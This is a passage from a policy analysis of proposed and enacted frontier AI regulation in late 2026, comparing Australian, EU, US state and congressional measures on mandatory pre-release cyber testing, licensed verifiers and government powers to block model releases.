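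Australia announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate too. Frontier AI companies that want to operate there would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and keep up with new standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that much is missing, including draft legislation, a start date, a definition of a frontier company and any account of what the independent evaluation would involve. The announcement apparently does not require that evaluation to take place before release.

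| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Does it require a cyber test before release? |
|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Only if the developer's own framework does |
| Illinois, SB 315 | In force from 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Only if the developer's own framework does; the audit checks compliance |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed; the state must certify verifiers by 2028 | No; they concern who is qualified to verify or audit |
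| EU AI Act | In force; the Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 | It requires evaluation of systemic risks; the code of practice adds cyber offence |
| Australia's plan | Announced, with no draft law | Undecided; it would require companies to allow independent evaluation |
| Paris declaration | Signed, with no timetable or sanctions reported | No binding duty |

The markup of OpenAI's blueprint argues that a mandatory test would have real force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. The workload need not be enormous. If five developers each released four covered models a year, and each test took a team three weeks, the tests would take 60 team-weeks a year, which two teams could manage. Finding enough good people for even two teams may be harder than finding the money, because developers want to hire them too.

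### The power to block a release

Only the last remedy, letting an official stop a release, deals directly with a developer that takes a proper test, fails it and launches anyway. It is also the most dangerous to get wrong, because the official could block a harmless release or favour one company over another. Developers experienced this to some degree in June.

Three bills in Congress, which Hashim and colleagues compared on 4 December, would create the power in different ways. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

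| | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Sen. Adam Schiff |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Who decides on release | The developer, unless the government blocks a dangerous model | The developer, within federal safety standards; the commerce secretary can block | The government |
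| Approval needed before release | No | No licence described, but the model must meet the standards | Yes |

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, has the fullest published detail, though Trahan has since revised the bill. A developer would have to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it is deployed. Giving the model to outside partners would count as deployment, so a staged release would not postpone the duty. If the partners were bound to secrecy for security reasons, the developer could delay publication but would still have to send the report to the government. The report would cover the developer's assessments under its own framework, and the bill sets no cyber test of its own.

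The largest companies would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation. The verifier would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold a bad report. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A suspension order would take effect as soon as the company received it.

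To meet the bill's definition, a risk must involve more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Anthropic has privately shared its own draft bill, which uses similar numbers, with members of Congress. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents disclosed so far has caused damage on that scale. Even if a model had completed a cyber range, officials would still have to argue that a billion-dollar attack was close. An emergency power of this kind therefore does little about a developer that ignores an ordinary bad result. A licence does much more, because a model that fails the test can't be released.

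Anthropic's draft would restrain the government further. The Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could stop one at all, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Such a law would probably have made the department's June order against Anthropic, issued without going to court, much harder to impose. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this limit, but requiring a judge's approval is still a sensible protection against an official with a grudge, provided the court can act within days and hear classified evidence.

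The SAFE AI Act seems the strongest of the three on testing, because government evaluators would examine a model before the company's own staff could use it. Its sponsors announced an outline on 19 November (Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, but the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately. At the recent pace, the leading model would change about eleven times in those 18 months.

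None of these bills is close to becoming law. President Trump suggested in September that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI (Reuters, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). The midterm elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so even if every Democrat voted to override, about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join them. So far the SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor.

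### Is a law worth the wait?

The best argument for a law is that it reaches developers who don't sign up for voluntary testing. In September a coalition of campaign groups told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). One signatory, FAR.AI, tests models' safeguards and might well get more work if audits became compulsory. The argument still holds, because careless developers can decline every invitation to test, while careful ones would probably test their models without a law.

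A law also eases the competitive pressure on developers who do sign up, because everyone covered has to wait for the same test, but it is less certain to end secrecy. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would make companies publish the verifiers' reports. They could still redact trade secrets and anything that might endanger cybersecurity or national security, and a cyber test produces a lot of both kinds of information. Unlike in a voluntary scheme, the government could see the full report and challenge excessive redactions.

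Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. If she is right, a weak scheme now followed by a strong law in 2029 is a worse plan than it sounds, because by then testers would find the models harder to understand.

Voluntary schemes can be quicker than legislation, which is the usual reply in their defence. Developers can agree on a new test in a few weeks, while Illinois needs until 2028 for its first audit. But Congress can sometimes move quickly too. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks. And industry can be slow, having discussed a standards body since before mid-September without launching one.

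The shortage of testers is a better objection. If a law requires twenty thorough tests a year and the country has enough testers for only eight, the other twelve will be done badly but still receive official approval. In July, the FRONTIER Act addressed this by starting the verification duty up to a year after the government licensed the first verifier able to take on a client. Companies would not have to hire verifiers before any were available, but the duty would be postponed indefinitely if nobody qualified.

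Testing also depends on candour, and an engineer may tell a friendly tester that a filter is unreliable but say nothing to an inspector who can fine the company. Australia's parliamentary committee on AI has suggested expanding "limited use" protections, which restrict how officials can use information a company volunteered if they later take action against it. The government has accepted a similar recommendation to explore such protections but hasn't promised to enact them. With them, the regulator would lose some evidence but probably receive more reports of near misses.

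The EU and Australian rules apply to foreign companies that want to do business there, which gives regulators leverage over any developer that needs those customers. Those rules don't reach a foreign developer that publishes its weights and doesn't care about selling there. A voluntary American scheme wouldn't reach it either, so such developers are a reason to keep delays short, not to prefer voluntary testing.

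### Law for the duty, industry for the method

Much of this disagreement disappears if the law requires the test and someone else designs it. Congress is slow but can compel every developer to take part, whereas an industry body lacks that power but could replace an outdated cyber range in a month. In a press release reposted by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom endorsed the FRONTIER Act and argued that writing perfect rules "and freezing them in place won't work". He wants competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes.

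The EU already does something like this by separating the legal duty from the agreed method of meeting it. Meta declined to sign the code of practice in 2025, but the AI Act still applies to it, so it has to satisfy the Commission by other means. Under SAFA as currently planned, a company that doesn't join would be bound by neither a duty nor an agreed method.

In the United States, a law might require every covered developer to have its model's hacking ability tested before anyone outside the company gets access, and to give the regulator the full result. The law would also set out what happens after a failure. SAFA, or a body like it, would choose the ranges, the number of attempts and the token budget, and change them when models became too capable for them. The regulator would have to approve these choices and would need the power to impose its own. Otherwise, the companies could write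 a mandatory test that none of them would ever fail.

The FRONTIER Act would use many verifiers instead of one standards body. Each would propose its own benchmarks and methods when applying for a licence, and could lose the licence if those methods became obsolete or the models it had approved proved unsafe. Competition among verifiers might produce better tests, but it might also produce more lenient ones, since the developer chooses and pays its verifier. The bill would protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the risk of losing their licence would have to be their main incentive to test properly.

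There are so few frontier developers that a market for private assessors may not be worth building. The markup of OpenAI's blueprint suggests that the government could assess the roughly five laboratories faster and more independently than a new private industry could. Companies would still help design the tests, but officials would run them. As long as the government pays for enough good testers, this looks like the better choice for offensive cyber capability, because the most realistic tests are classified anyway.

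Some decisions should not be left to the industry, most importantly who has to be tested. The FRONTIER Act's verification duty would cover only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A developer that spends less would escape it, even if its model were just as capable at hacking. The July text also lets the regulator raise these thresholds, and the computing threshold of 10^26 operations, but not lower them. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models will need less computing power, and the regulator would be unable to lower the computing threshold to cover them.
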